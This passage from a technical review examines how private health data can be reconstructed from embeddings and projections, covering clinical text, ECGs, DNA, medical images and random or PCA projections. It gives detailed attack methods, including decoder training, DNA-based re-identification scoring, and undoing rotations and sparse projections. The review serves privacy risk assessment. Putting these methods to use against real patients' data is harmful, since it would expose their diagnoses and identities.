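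Chen and colleagues tested ALGEN on ordinary web text, not clinical text, and it often lost the details that would identify someone. They compared the names, dates and numbers in the originals with those in the reconstructions using the F1 score, which is high only if the attack recovers most of the true items and adds few false ones. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the score was 22 out of 100 overall and 14 for dates.

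ZSInvert, also from 2025, still queries the encoder but does not need a decoder trained for it, so the same attack works on different encoders. A general language model generates possible continuations of a text, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding.

### Short health prompts and commercial encoders

Elaasar and Lopes, in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied Vec2Text to newer commercial encoders. They collected 800 texts of each of several kinds, each 60 to 80 characters long. The health-related texts were instructions people might give a chatbot, selected for containing words such as "symptom" or "surgery". The table shows how many texts the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

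| Encoder | Health-related instructions | General instructions | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% | 14.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% | 9.0% |

Health-related instructions were the easiest to recover for all three encoders. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that repetitive phrasing may be part of the reason, since many of these instructions begin with something like "What are the symptoms of". A decoder that has learned this pattern gets half the sentence right without using the embedding. The researchers did not run the attack with shuffled embeddings, or with none, so their results don't show how much of the recovered text the decoder could have guessed without the embedding. They also did not measure how often the attack recovered the sensitive part, such as the name of the disease.

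The researchers also note that they tested one attack and trained each model once, so small differences may be due to chance. Most importantly, the texts were prompts about health topics and contained no patient records, so the researchers warn against applying the results to clinical notes.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues used Vec2Text to recover 92% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base embeddings. Vec2Text recovered only 9.0% from the same encoder when Elaasar and Lopes tested it. They trained the attack on web passages instead of Wikipedia, allowed at most five rounds of correction and kept one candidate in each round, whereas Morris and colleagues had used up to 50 rounds and several candidates. Low recovery in one test is therefore weak evidence that an encoder is safe, because an attacker who uses more rounds and candidates may recover much more.

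### Names in word vectors

All of these attacks start from the embedding of a particular text, but hospitals can also leak names by publishing a table of word vectors, with one vector for each word in a vocabulary. A program learns the vectors from a large collection of text and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. If the text is clinical notes with the names left in, the patients' names become entries in the table. A first name and a surname that often appear together may then have related vectors, which could help an attacker match them.

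Morris and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues recovered full names from word vectors trained on medical data. This was a leak of training data rather than a reconstruction attack. Removing names before training would prevent this leak, but it would not protect a patient's name in a new note that someone later runs through the trained encoder.

In a 2021 study that Morris and colleagues also cite, Eric Lehman and colleagues tried to extract names and other sensitive information from a language model trained on clinical notes, but they failed to recover exact text.

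### How length, domain and access change the results

An encoder produces the same number of values for ten words as for a thousand, so a longer text has fewer values per word. From embeddings made by OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, Vec2Text exactly recovered 60.9% of web passages of about 32 tokens, but only 8.0% of those averaging 81 tokens.

Exact-match rates exaggerate this decline because one wrong word in a long passage counts as a failure. Morris and colleagues also report a token F1 score, which measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how much the words in the reconstruction overlap with those in the original. The table gives this score for several kinds of text that differed from the attack's training data.

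| Text | Average length in tokens | First guess | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 15.7 | 73.8 | 98.6 |
| MIMIC-III notes | 32 | 33.1 | 80.8 |
| COVID-19 research (TREC-COVID) | 125.4 | 36.3 | 58.6 |
| Biomedical research (BioASQ) | 127.4 | 35.7 | 59.5 |
| Nutrition and medicine (NFCorpus) | 127.7 | 39.6 | 64.8 |

Part of the score of about 60 for the longer medical texts comes from common words such as "the" and "of", which any fluent guess would include. That is why the first guesses already score between 36 and 40. Correction adds another 20 to 25 points, so the embeddings of these texts still reveal a good deal.

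Morris and colleagues did not test texts longer than 128 tokens, and a discharge summary can be many times that length. If a hospital stores one embedding for a whole summary, an attacker would probably recover the topic and some of the main terms, but few complete sentences. However, search systems often split documents into passages and store an embedding for each one. Short passages would remove much of the protection, because an attacker who steals their embeddings can reconstruct the passages one at a time and join them.

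Attacks are also less accurate on text from an unfamiliar domain. Vec2Text recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages exactly but only 26% of clinical notes of the same length, which are full of abbreviations that seldom appear in Wikipedia. When Chen and colleagues used a decoder trained on one collection of web text to attack text-embedding-ada-002 embeddings of another, it scored 19 on ROUGE-L, compared with 24 for a decoder trained on the collection being attacked. Hospitals should not rely on this difference, because researchers can obtain real clinical notes through databases such as MIMIC-III, and an attacker who trained a decoder on those would probably close much of the gap.

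Keeping the encoder's name secret is unlikely to help much if the encoder is public. Pan and colleagues built a program that narrowed down the candidates by vector length, then chose among them with a trained classifier. It correctly identified which of their eight language models had produced a set of embeddings every time.

Blocking queries is more useful, since Vec2Text loses most of its accuracy without them. But the surrogate attack and ALGEN use leaked pairs of text and embeddings instead of queries, and ALGEN barely improves with more than 1,000 pairs. A single breach could expose that many if a hospital keeps its notes and their embeddings in the same database.

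## What has been recovered from embeddings of heart signals, DNA, images and structured records?

Researchers have reconstructed ECGs and short stretches of DNA closely from their embeddings, and medical images more roughly. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to recover laboratory values or diagnosis codes from the embedding of a structured health record. A reconstructed ECG, DNA sequence or scan can be wrong in many places and still reveal a disease or identify the patient, so it is harder to judge than a reconstructed note, which anyone can check for the patient's name.

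### Heart signals

Lee and colleagues describe their attack, SHINE, as the first to turn ECG embeddings back into heart traces. Their attacker can send ECGs to a cloud service and keep the embeddings that come back, but only a limited number of times. This may leave too few pairs to train a good decoder, so the attacker makes more:

1. A network called the mapper learns from the real pairs to imitate the service's encoder.
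2. The attacker uses the mapper to produce synthetic pairs of ECGs and embeddings, without any further queries.
3. A second network, the inverter, learns from the pairs to turn an embedding into an ECG. The attacker then runs it on the stolen embeddings.

Lee and colleagues attacked four ECG encoders: ECGFounder, MERL, ECGFM-KED and ST-MEM. They trained the attack on PTB-XL, a public collection of German ECGs, and tested it on CPSC2018, which comes from Chinese hospitals. An attacker therefore doesn't need recordings from the hospital whose embeddings they have stolen. The researchers measured the error in the rebuilt waveform, its correlation with the original, and the intervals between parts of the heartbeat. They describe the reconstructions as high-fidelity.

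The paper's best-known figure, 99.6%, comes from running disease classifiers on both the original and the rebuilt ECGs. For ST-MEM, with 1,000 pairs from real queries, the AUROC on rebuilt ECGs was 99.6% of the AUROC on the originals. If the classifiers scored 0.900 on the originals, they would score about 0.896 on the reconstructions. The figure does not mean that the attack recovered 99.6% of the waveform or revealed the right disease for 99.6% of patients. It also makes the reconstructions look better than they are, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. In this example, useless reconstructions would still reach about 56% of the original AUROC.

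An attacker who only wants to know the disease could train a classifier directly on the embeddings, since the service provides them for tasks such as diagnosis. The waveform and interval measurements are better evidence of what reconstruction adds.

The 99.6% is also the highest figure that Lee and colleagues report, perhaps partly because of the encoder. *Benchmarking ECG Foundational Models* (2025) lists ST-MEM as a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of its input. This training favours embeddings that keep the details of the waveform. With only four encoders, though, the effect of the training method is hard to separate from that of other differences.

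It remains unclear whether a rebuilt ECG also keeps enough individual detail to identify the patient. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, re-identified people from short pieces of real ECG recordings with 85% accuracy. Their data came from 109 people, and the attacker's network had already trained on ECGs from the people it was supposed to recognise. It also matched 15.6% of strangers to one of those people, so an attacker who searched the ECGs of 10,000 strangers could expect about 1,560 false matches. Lee and colleagues did work with reconstructed ECGs, but tested them for disease, not identity.

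### DNA sequences

Kreuer and colleagues attacked three public DNA encoders. DNABERT-2 turns a sequence into 768 numbers, Nucleotide Transformer v2 (NTv2) into 1,024, and Evo 2 into 4,096. Each embedding is the average of the vectors for the pieces of the sequence.

The researchers trained one decoder for each encoder. The decoder first expands the embedding into 16 vectors and estimates the sequence's length. It then fills in all the positions at once, using the 16 vectors and what it has computed about the other positions, and marks where the sequence ends. The training data were roughly one to four million stretches of the human reference genome for each of 14 lengths. The test used 50,000 stretches of each length that did not overlap with the training data.

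Kreuer and colleagues scored each reconstruction with Levenshtein similarity. This measure counts the single-letter substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn the reconstruction into the original, divides that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Random letters drawn in the proportions found in human DNA score between 0.34 and 0.44, depending on length.

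| Length in letters | DNABERT-2 | NTv2 | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The attack recovered 96% of 25-letter DNA sequences without error from Evo 2 embeddings, and 71% from NTv2 embeddings. At 100 letters, these figures fell to 2% and 4%. The attack reached a similarity of 0.67 at that length, but random letters may score as much as 0.44. Measured from 0.44, the attack got only about 40% of the way to a perfect score.

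Evo 2's low score at 10 letters doesn't fit the pattern. The researchers suspect that the encoder behaves differently near the ends of a sequence, and the ends make up most of a very short sequence, but they haven't confirmed this.

DNABERT-2 was much harder to invert. For 100-letter sequences, its decoder placed 25% of letters correctly, about as many as random guessing among four letters would. This measure can understate how much was recovered, because one missing letter shifts all the letters after it. Even so, nobody could learn much from one of these reconstructions alone.

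These averages come from the reference genome, so they do not show whether the attack recovers a patient's own variants. Kreuer and colleagues tested this on 338 stretches of real people's DNA, each 25 letters long, that contained a variant and were not in the decoders' training data. The attack recovered 326 of them exactly from Evo 2 embeddings (96%), 248 from NTv2 embeddings (73%) and none from DNABERT-2 embeddings. A decoder that had only learned the reference genome would have filled in the usual letters, so the variants must have come from the embeddings. For short sequences, the attack can therefore recover what distinguishes one person from another.

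### Identifying a person from fragments of DNA

Kreuer and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could use the reconstructions to identify a person. They took 1,000 people from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection of human DNA, and assumed the attacker had genetic data for all of them. They also assumed the attacker had intercepted the embeddings of several 25-letter windows of one person's DNA, with a separate embedding for each of the two copies of the chromosome.

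If the attacker knows where the windows lie in the genome, they reconstruct both copies of each window and give every candidate c a score:

S(c) = Σ q(c, w), summed over the windows w

Here q(c, w) is the average similarity between the two reconstructed copies of window w and the candidate's own two copies, paired in whichever way fits better. The attacker names the candidate with the highest total. If the attacker doesn't know where the windows lie, they first search the reference genome for places that match each reconstruction, then use a similar score.

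The table shows the smallest number of windows, among those tested, that identified the right person at least 99% of the time.

| Windows | Attacker knows their positions | Evo 2 | NTv2 | DNABERT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen to contain common variants | Yes | 32 | 32 | 256 |
| Chosen to contain common variants | No | 64 | 128 | Not reached with 2,048 |
| Random | Yes | 512 | 512 | 4,096 |
| Random | No | 2,048 | 2,048 | Not reached with 4,096 |

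Thirty-two windows cover only 800 positions in a genome of about three billion. Random windows identify people less efficiently because most of them are the same in nearly everyone.

The decoder for DNABERT-2 embeddings did not recover a single variant window exactly, yet 256 windows were enough to identify people when the attacker knew the positions. Each poor reconstruction is still slightly more similar, on average, to the right person's DNA than to anyone else's. If the errors in different windows are largely independent, the right person's lead in total similarity score grows in proportion to the number of windows, while the random variation grows only with its square root, so enough windows make the match clear. A hospital that checked only the quality of individual reconstructions would have missed this risk.

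Without the positions, the attack on DNABERT-2 did no better than picking one of the 1,000 people at random. About three quarters of its reconstructions matched somewhere in the genome, but many may have matched in the wrong place. Withholding the positions might therefore protect DNABERT-2 embeddings from this attack, but it would not protect the other two. An attacker could also still narrow down the positions using information about the test that produced the data. The researchers used slightly different scores and candidate data when the positions were unknown, so the table does not show the exact effect of withholding them.

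The test favoured the attacker in some ways. The right person was always among the candidates, and the attacker knew in which direction to read each sequence. A real attacker would also need genetic data from the candidates. An attacker with that data could skip reconstruction, run the data through the public encoder and compare embeddings directly, as Bajar and colleagues did with brain scans. Kreuer and colleagues did not test this direct comparison.

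### Medical images

Two attacks on medical images began with very different information and had seemingly conflicting results. Subbanna and colleagues reconstructed brain scans well enough to match most of them to the right person, while *Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain* found no recognisable image in any of its tests.

In the attack that failed, the attacker has only a fine-tuned model's parameters and must first estimate the embeddings of the training images. The researchers tried this with X-rays, pathology slides and eye images, using twelve specialist medical encoders and four general ones. They estimated embeddings more successfully for X-rays than for the other two. They could not turn the estimates into recognisable pictures for any of the three, although similar attacks have worked on everyday photographs.

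The study also found that linear probing, which leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on its embeddings, consistently stops the complete attack. Linear probing protects a model's training images, but not embeddings that a hospital releases.

A model can also retain traces of an image even when nobody can extract it. *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, by Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues, compared medical image models trained with a particular image against otherwise identical models trained without it. It found memorisation in every combination of model and dataset tested. The unrecognisable pictures are therefore evidence about current reconstruction methods and don't prove that the models retained nothing from their training images.

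Subbanna and colleagues gave their attacker much more information. Their two networks, U-Net and SegNet, outline structures in three-dimensional brain scans, and the attacker had each network's exact internal representation of the target scan. Judging by the layer sizes in the paper, this was a grid of 14 × 14 × 14 points with at least 128 numbers at each point, or about 350,000 numbers in all. The brain-scan embeddings that Bajar and colleagues tested had at most 2,048 numbers. The grid also preserves the rough position of everything in the scan. A successful attack on such a large representation is weak evidence that attacks would work on the shorter vectors hospitals are likely to share.

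The researchers used structural similarity to compare each reconstruction with other people's scans as well as the correct one, an important comparison that is missing from many image studies.

| Network | Similarity to the correct scan | Similarity to other people's scans | Correct matches out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.73 | 0.50 | 30 |
| SegNet | 0.61 | 0.49 | 26 |

A score of about 0.5 gives almost no information about the patient, because aligned scans of any two brains look fairly alike. The number of matches also depended on the measure. When the researchers compared the same U-Net reconstructions by correlation instead, they matched only 16 of the 40.

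Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Chest X-ray Reconstruction from Foundation Model Vector Embeddings*, studied a case closer to a real release of embeddings. They used RAD-DINO, an encoder for medical images, to produce almost 2.5 million embeddings from a private collection of chest X-rays, then trained a network to generate each X-ray from its embedding. They tested the network on 14,140 X-rays of 2,000 patients from MIMIC, a separate public collection.

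The reconstructions showed the main anatomy and the angle from which the X-ray was taken, but were smoother than the originals and had less contrast. Text and markers in the images were unreadable, which matters for privacy because such text can include identifying details.

Li and colleagues report only one numerical result, a Fréchet inception distance of 102. This measures the difference between the overall statistics of two sets of images, with 0 meaning they are identical, so a high value means that the reconstructions as a group did not look like real X-rays. It does not measure whether each reconstruction resembled the right patient. Because most chest X-rays share the same basic anatomy, a network could produce a plausible chest without recovering anything distinctive. RAD-DINO had also trained on the MIMIC images, which may have made them easier to reconstruct than new patients'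 X-rays. The study shows that real embeddings can yield recognisable chest X-rays, but not how much they reveal about individuals.

*Medical Data Under Shadow Attacks via Hybrid Model Inversion* (Azhar, Thielen and Langlotz, 2025) describes MEDUSA, an attack that tries to reconstruct images from even less information. It starts from a classifier's output, which has one number for each possible diagnosis or category. The attacker knows the classifier's architecture but not its weights, and trains a substitute on similar images. They then find the training images whose outputs are closest to the target's and average them to make a starting image. A gradient search adjusts this image 500 times, and a decoder refines the result using the original output.

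Across six medical datasets, the reconstructions' structural similarity to the true images averaged 0.63, ranging from 0.55 for skin photographs to 0.70 for chest X-rays. Azhar and colleagues conclude that a classifier's output can be enough to reconstruct sensitive images.

Their results suggest that much of the similarity came from the attacker's prior. The retinal dataset has five categories, so the attacker had only five numbers about each eye, yet the reconstructions scored 0.64. Five numbers cannot describe the blood vessels in a particular retina, but an attacker who has seen other retinal photographs already knows roughly what a retina looks like. In a preliminary test on handwritten digits, the gradient search scored 0.70 when it started from the average of similar images and 0.25 when it started from random noise. Rounding the classifier's outputs did not significantly affect the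 reconstructions.

The researchers also trained classifiers on the reconstructed images alone, which had an average AUROC of 0.47, no better than guessing, compared with 0.89 for classifiers trained on the full set of real images. Adding the reconstructions to real images did help. Comparing each reconstruction with other patients' images, as Subbanna and colleagues did, would be more informative.

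### Structured health records

No published study appears to have trained a decoder to recover laboratory values, diagnosis codes or drugs from the embeddings of a structured-record encoder. The same seems true of features from wearable devices, such as daily step counts. Wang, Bao and colleagues attacked transformed intensive-care records (covered in a later section), but those vectors did not come from a neural encoder.

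The closest evidence comes from Tonekaboni and colleagues, whose memorisation tests included one on embeddings. They used their health-record model, EHRMamba2, to embed the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in patients' records, then trained a classifier to predict sensitive diagnoses from the embeddings. The AUROC stayed around 0.5 for infectious disease, substance abuse and mental health, even when the classifier had access to some of the model's training data.

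Another of their tests makes this result less reassuring. Given the first 50 codes of a record, the model predicted the same groups of diagnoses with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.75, even though the researchers had removed codes directly related to the condition. The model must have had some information about these diagnoses, so the classifier may have failed to find it, or the extracted embeddings may not have contained it. Hegselmann and colleagues found that health-record embeddings support a range of clinical predictions. The result for one model and one kind of classifier is therefore weak evidence that such embeddings hide diagnoses.

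The researchers also did not attempt a reconstruction attack, which would mean trying to recover the 10, 20 or 50 codes that went into the embedding.

Tonekaboni and colleagues also compared the model's confidence on 10,000 records, some from its training data and some not, and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The continuations that came closest to patients' real histories consisted mostly of routine laboratory tests with normal results, which reveal little. In one of a few more worrying cases, the model was given a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little other detail, and it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. They flagged this as possible memorisation, though the model could also have learned a general link between falls and alcohol.

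Reconstruction would probably work on at least some structured records. Song and Raghunathan recovered words from averages of word vectors, and many health-record encoders average the vectors for medical codes in a similar way. The attacker would also know the complete list of possible codes, and could train a classifier for each one to decide whether it was in the record, as Pan and colleagues did with body parts. If a hospital writes its records as text and embeds them with a language model, an attacker could try the text attacks from the previous section.

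Other features of structured records could limit an attack. A patient may have hundreds of entries, and an average reveals less about each entry as more are included. Some encoders also discard detail before computing the embedding. The invented patient in the first section had an entry for "creatinine, high", so an attacker could recover at most that category, not her exact level. Rare codes are often the most identifying, but they would probably be hard to recover because a decoder has few examples to learn from.

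Until someone publishes a test of these expectations, hospitals have no direct evidence that embeddings of structured records resist reconstruction, and no measured recovery rate from which to estimate the risk.

### Why recovery varies

As with Vec2Text, low recovery may reflect a weak attack rather than a safe encoder. In a smaller experiment, Kreuer and colleagues trained decoders on 100,000 sequences of each length instead of millions. For Evo 2, similarity at 25 letters was 0.73, compared with 1.00 in the main experiment. At 100 letters it was 0.44, no higher than the top of the range for random letters. The main experiment may also underestimate the risk, since the decoders for Evo 2 and NTv2 were still improving when training stopped.

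The choice of layer also matters. The smaller experiment compared embeddings from four layers of each encoder, and the table shows the results for 25-letter sequences.

| Encoder | Layer used in the main experiment | Most easily inverted layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2 | 0.50 (layer 12) | 0.72 (layer 3) |
| NTv2 | 0.91 (layer 29) | 0.96 (layer 15) |
| Evo 2 | 0.73 (block 26) | 0.73 (block 26) |

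DNABERT-2's apparent resistance therefore depends partly on using its last layer. A hospital that used embeddings from an earlier layer, perhaps because they worked better for some task, would lose much of the protection. Kreuer and colleagues could not tell why DNABERT-2 was harder to invert than the other two encoders, because the three differ in architecture, size, training data and how they split up a sequence.

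An encoder's task may influence which details it keeps. Subbanna and colleagues removed the skull from the brain scans in their main experiment. When they left it in, the similarity of the U-Net reconstructions to the originals fell from 0.73 to 0.50. They suggest that a network keeps more of an image when it has to outline a larger part of it, and the brain takes up a smaller part of the image when the skull is included. But scans with skulls also contain more to reconstruct, which could explain some of the fall.

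Longer inputs are usually harder to recover, even when the embedding is large enough to hold them. Each DNA letter is one of four, so it carries at most two bits, and 100 letters carry at most 200 bits. An Evo 2 embedding has 4,096 numbers and could easily hold that much. The difficulty is separating the letters' contributions after the encoder has averaged them, and a better decoder might recover more.

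Longer stretches of DNA are harder to reconstruct from their embeddings but more likely to contain identifying variants, so a hospital that embedded longer stretches would not necessarily make patients safer. Kreuer and colleagues therefore conclude that no sequence length is safe in itself.

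## What information does a projection remove, and what does it leave?

A linear projection that reduces a vector's dimension always removes some information, and we can identify exactly what with simple algebra. How much of it an attacker can recover depends on the number of dimensions removed, how the data vary from patient to patient, whether the attacker knows the projection, and how many known pairs they have.

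Let x be a vector of m numbers, which may be a patient's raw data or an embedding. The projection is a matrix P with k rows and m columns, and the hospital releases

y = Px

Each row of P holds the weights for one released number, so y has k numbers.

### The part that disappears

Suppose a hospital standardises two laboratory values so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across patients. For each patient, it releases only the scaled sum y = Px, where x is the pair of standardised values and P = (1/√2, 1/√2). Patients with the values (1.2, 0.8) and (2.0, 0.0) both get y ≈ 1.41. Their difference, (0.8, −0.8), lies in the null space of P, the set of all vectors v for which Pv = 0. Adding any of these vectors to x leaves y unchanged.

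If k is smaller than m and no row of P is a weighted sum of the others, the null space has m − k dimensions. Every x then splits into a part inside the null space, which vanishes, and a part at right angles to it, which y determines exactly. An attacker who knows P can compute the surviving part with the pseudo-inverse:

x̂ = Pᵀ(PPᵀ)⁻¹ y

This is the shortest vector that fits y. For both of the patients above, it is (1.0, 1.0).

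Liu, Kargupta and Ryan (2006), in *Random Projection-Based Multiplicative Data Perturbation for Privacy Preserving Distributed Data Mining*, proposed random projection as a way for organisations to pool private records for analysis. They conclude that even someone who knows the projection matrix P cannot find the exact value of every number in the original record x from its projection y. They also show that if all k rows of P remain independent after any l columns are removed, every equation the attacker can derive from y contains at least l + 1 unknown values. For a random projection from 100 values to 50, every equation contains at least 51 unknowns.

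This argument treats all the vectors that fit y as equally plausible. In practice, an attacker knows a good deal about what patients' data look like and can rule out most of these vectors.

### What correlation gives back

Suppose the attacker knows the data's covariance matrix S, which holds the variance of each value and the covariance of each pair of values. They could estimate it from another hospital's records. If the data are centred, meaning that each value has an average of zero, the attacker can look for the matrix B that makes the average of ‖x − By‖² as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

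B · E[yyᵀ] = E[xyᵀ]

where E is the average over patients. Because y = Px, the right-hand side is SPᵀ, and E[yyᵀ] is PSPᵀ. The best linear estimate is therefore

x̂ = S Pᵀ (P S Pᵀ)⁻¹ y

The ridge decoder described earlier approaches the same matrix as the number of known pairs grows, so an attacker with many pairs does not need to know P or S. If the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, no decoder has a smaller average squared error than this matrix. For other data, a non-linear decoder may do better.

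If the two laboratory values have a correlation of 0.9, then PSPᵀ = (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/2 = 1.9, and both entries of SPᵀ are 1.9/√2. The estimate of each value is y/√2, which is the average of the two values. The error in the first value is half the difference between them, (x₁ − x₂)/2, and its variance is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9)/4 = 0.05. The attacker therefore recovers each value with an R² of 0.95, even though the projection removes half the dimensions.

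If the values were uncorrelated, the attacker would make the same estimate, but the error variance and R² would both be 0.5. The projection removes only the difference between the two values, and values that rise and fall together rarely differ by much.

The choice of P also affects how well the attacker recovers the two values. The table shows this for three different releases, each a single number.

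| Released number | R² for each value, correlation 0.9 | R² for each value, no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled sum | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| First value only | 1.00 and 0.81 | 1.00 and 0.00 |
| Scaled difference | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

Releasing only the first value is the same as deleting a column from the record. The pseudo-inverse gives 0 for the deleted value, but an attacker who knows the covariance predicts it as 0.9 times the first and recovers 81% of its variance. A hospital that deletes a sensitive laboratory result therefore hides little if it keeps a closely related one.

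When all values are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the pseudo-inverse gives the best linear estimate, and the attacker's average R² is exactly k/m. The number of dimensions removed is a fair measure of the information removed only in that case. Health data rarely meet these conditions, since height is correlated with weight and one kidney test with another.

### Why PCA suits an attacker who knows the matrix

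In principal component analysis (PCA), the rows of P are the k directions along which the data vary most, all at right angles to each other. Let λ₁, λ₂, …, λₘ be the variances along all m directions, from largest to smallest. The best linear estimate then simplifies to Pᵀy, and its average squared error is

λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + … + λₘ

PCA's reconstruction error is the total variance in the discarded directions. No other linear projection to k numbers allows a smaller error, so the property that makes PCA useful for compression also makes it a poor way to hide data. In the laboratory example, the scaled sum has a variance of 1.9 and the scaled difference has a variance of 0.1. PCA keeps the sum, which gives the attacker an R² of 0.95, whereas keeping the difference would give 0.05.

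Practitioners often choose k so that the retained directions explain 90% to 95% of the variance, as Wani notes. For standardised data, this share equals the average R² of an attacker who knows P. A hospital that follows this rule therefore lets such an attacker recover 90% to 95% of the variance, however many dimensions it drops. By contrast, Wani gives an example in which reducing measurements of more than 20,000 genes to two dimensions for a plot may preserve less than 0.1% of the variance.

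A projection can also remove many dimensions from neural embeddings while changing them little. *SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026), a study of how to protect text embeddings stored for search, applied PCA to embeddings from several encoders. For one encoder, e5-large, dropping half the dimensions produced a relative error of 0.101, which means the embeddings lost about 1% (0.101 squared) of their total squared length.

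The share of variance that PCA keeps is an imperfect guide to how much private information remains. A rare diagnosis contributes little variance, so PCA may discard most of the information about it even while keeping 95% of the total. A hospital cannot rely on keeping the PCA matrix secret, because an attacker with similar records can run PCA on them and get roughly the same directions.

### Rotations and reflections remove nothing

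A rotation or reflection of the data uses a square matrix, with k = m, whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. It follows that PᵀP is the identity matrix, so

x = Pᵀy

The null space of P contains only the zero vector, so an attacker who knows P can recover every value exactly. All of the protection comes from keeping P secret.

An attacker may be able to undo a secret rotation without any known pairs. Liu, Kargupta and Ryan describe an attack that uses independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals such as several voices recorded by several microphones. If the original values are statistically independent and at most one of them is normally distributed, the method can recover them up to their order and scale. Laboratory values are usually correlated, though, so this attack would often recover some underlying factors instead of the values themselves.

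An attacker can also undo a rotation using only a sample of similar records. Liu, Giannella and Kargupta (2006), in *An Attacker's View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining*, observe that a rotation turns the principal directions along with the data but leaves the variances along them unchanged. The attacker runs PCA on the sample and on the released data, then pairs up the directions in order of variance. Each direction could point either way, so m directions have 2ᵐ possible combinations of signs. The attacker tries them all and keeps the one that makes the rotated sample look most like the released data.

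The researchers tested this on the ages, education levels and weekly working hours of people in a US census dataset. The attacker had a separate sample, 5% of the size of the released set of records, and recovered data that closely matched the originals.

Three values have only eight combinations of signs, but an embedding of 768 numbers has 2⁷⁶⁸. *A Survey of Attack Techniques on Privacy-Preserving Data Perturbation Methods* (2008) calls the attack infeasible for high-dimensional data. An attacker might still be able to work out each sign separately, for example by checking which way the data are skewed. The attack can also fail if several directions have nearly the same variance, because the attacker may pair them wrongly.

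### Preserving distances preserves information

Rotations preserve the distance between every pair of records exactly. Random projections to fewer dimensions preserve distances approximately, and this is the main reason people use them. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, on which Liu, Kargupta and Ryan base their method, covers any set of s points and any error ε between 0 and 1. If

k ≥ 4 ln s / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

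then some map f to k dimensions satisfies

(1 − ε)‖a − b‖² ≤ ‖f(a) − f(b)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖a − b‖²

for every pair of points a and b in the set. A matrix of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, suitably scaled, works with high probability. For 10,000 patients, 443 dimensions are enough to keep every squared distance within 50% of its true value, and 2,126 are enough to keep it within 20%. The original number of dimensions, m, does not appear in the formula, so these figures would be the same for records with 10,000 values or a million.

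Projection also approximately preserves the similarities between vectors, so clustering and searches for similar patients still work on the projected data. For two vectors of length 1, Liu, Kargupta and Ryan show that the error in their inner product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) averages zero and has a variance of at most 2/k, where k is the number of dimensions after projection. With 200 dimensions, the standard deviation is at most 0.1.

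The same property helps an attacker. A projection hides a record by giving it the same y as other records, but the lemma rules out such collisions within the set it covers, because any two different records stay at least √(1 − ε) times their original distance apart. An attacker who knows P can therefore still carry out a linkage attack by projecting a list of candidate records and checking which one gives the released vector. This works even though countless other vectors also project to y, because none of them is on the list.

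Distances can reveal records even when P is secret. An attacker who knows the exact distances from an unknown record to m + 1 known records in general position can work out every value in the unknown record, much as a phone finds its position from its distances to several masts. Subtracting one squared-distance equation from the others cancels the squared unknowns and leaves m linear equations in m unknowns.

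Giannella, Liu and Kargupta (2009), in *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs*, developed an attack on secret rotations that needs fewer known records. Their attacker does not even know which released vectors belong to the known records. This could describe a few patients who pool their own results to attack a dataset that includes them. The attack has three steps:

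1. Look for released vectors whose lengths, and distances from each other, match those of the known records. If only one assignment fits, it must be correct.
2. Choose at random one of the rotations or reflections that turn the known records into their released vectors.
3. Reverse it to estimate another record. The attacker can calculate in advance how likely each estimate is to be accurate, and picks the most promising target.

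On a dataset of 18,668 records describing letters of the alphabet, not patients, with 16 values per record, an attacker who knew four records could estimate another to within 7% with a probability above 0.8. That probability applies to the record the attacker chose as the easiest target, so most records may have been safer. On artificial data with 100 values per record, the attacker needed about 60 known records.

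A record's vulnerability depends on its distance d from the nearest weighted sum of the known records. The attacker's estimate can be wrong by at most 2d, whichever rotation they choose. Patients whose results are close to a weighted sum of known patients' results are therefore the most exposed.

### Sparse records

A list of diagnosis codes is usually sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Suppose x has one position for each of 10,000 possible codes and a patient has ten of them, so x contains ten ones and 9,990 zeros. A hospital projects x to 379 numbers with a random matrix P. An attacker who knows P can very probably recover all ten codes exactly, even though the null space of P has 9,621 dimensions.

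Among all the vectors that satisfy Px = y, the attacker chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values:

minimise |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₘ| subject to Px = y

Standard optimisation software can solve this problem. The method works because every other solution equals the true record plus a vector from the null space of P. When P is random, those vectors tend to be spread over thousands of positions. Adding such a vector increases the sum across the record's 9,990 zeros by more than it can reduce the sum across its ten ones.

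Candès and Recht (2011), in *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models*, prove a precise version. Let x have at most s non-zero entries, let the entries of P be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, and choose any β > 1. If

k ≥ 2βs ln m + s

then the minimisation recovers x exactly with a probability of at least 1 − 2m⁻ᶠ, where

f = [√(β/(2s) + β − 1) − √(β/(2s))]²

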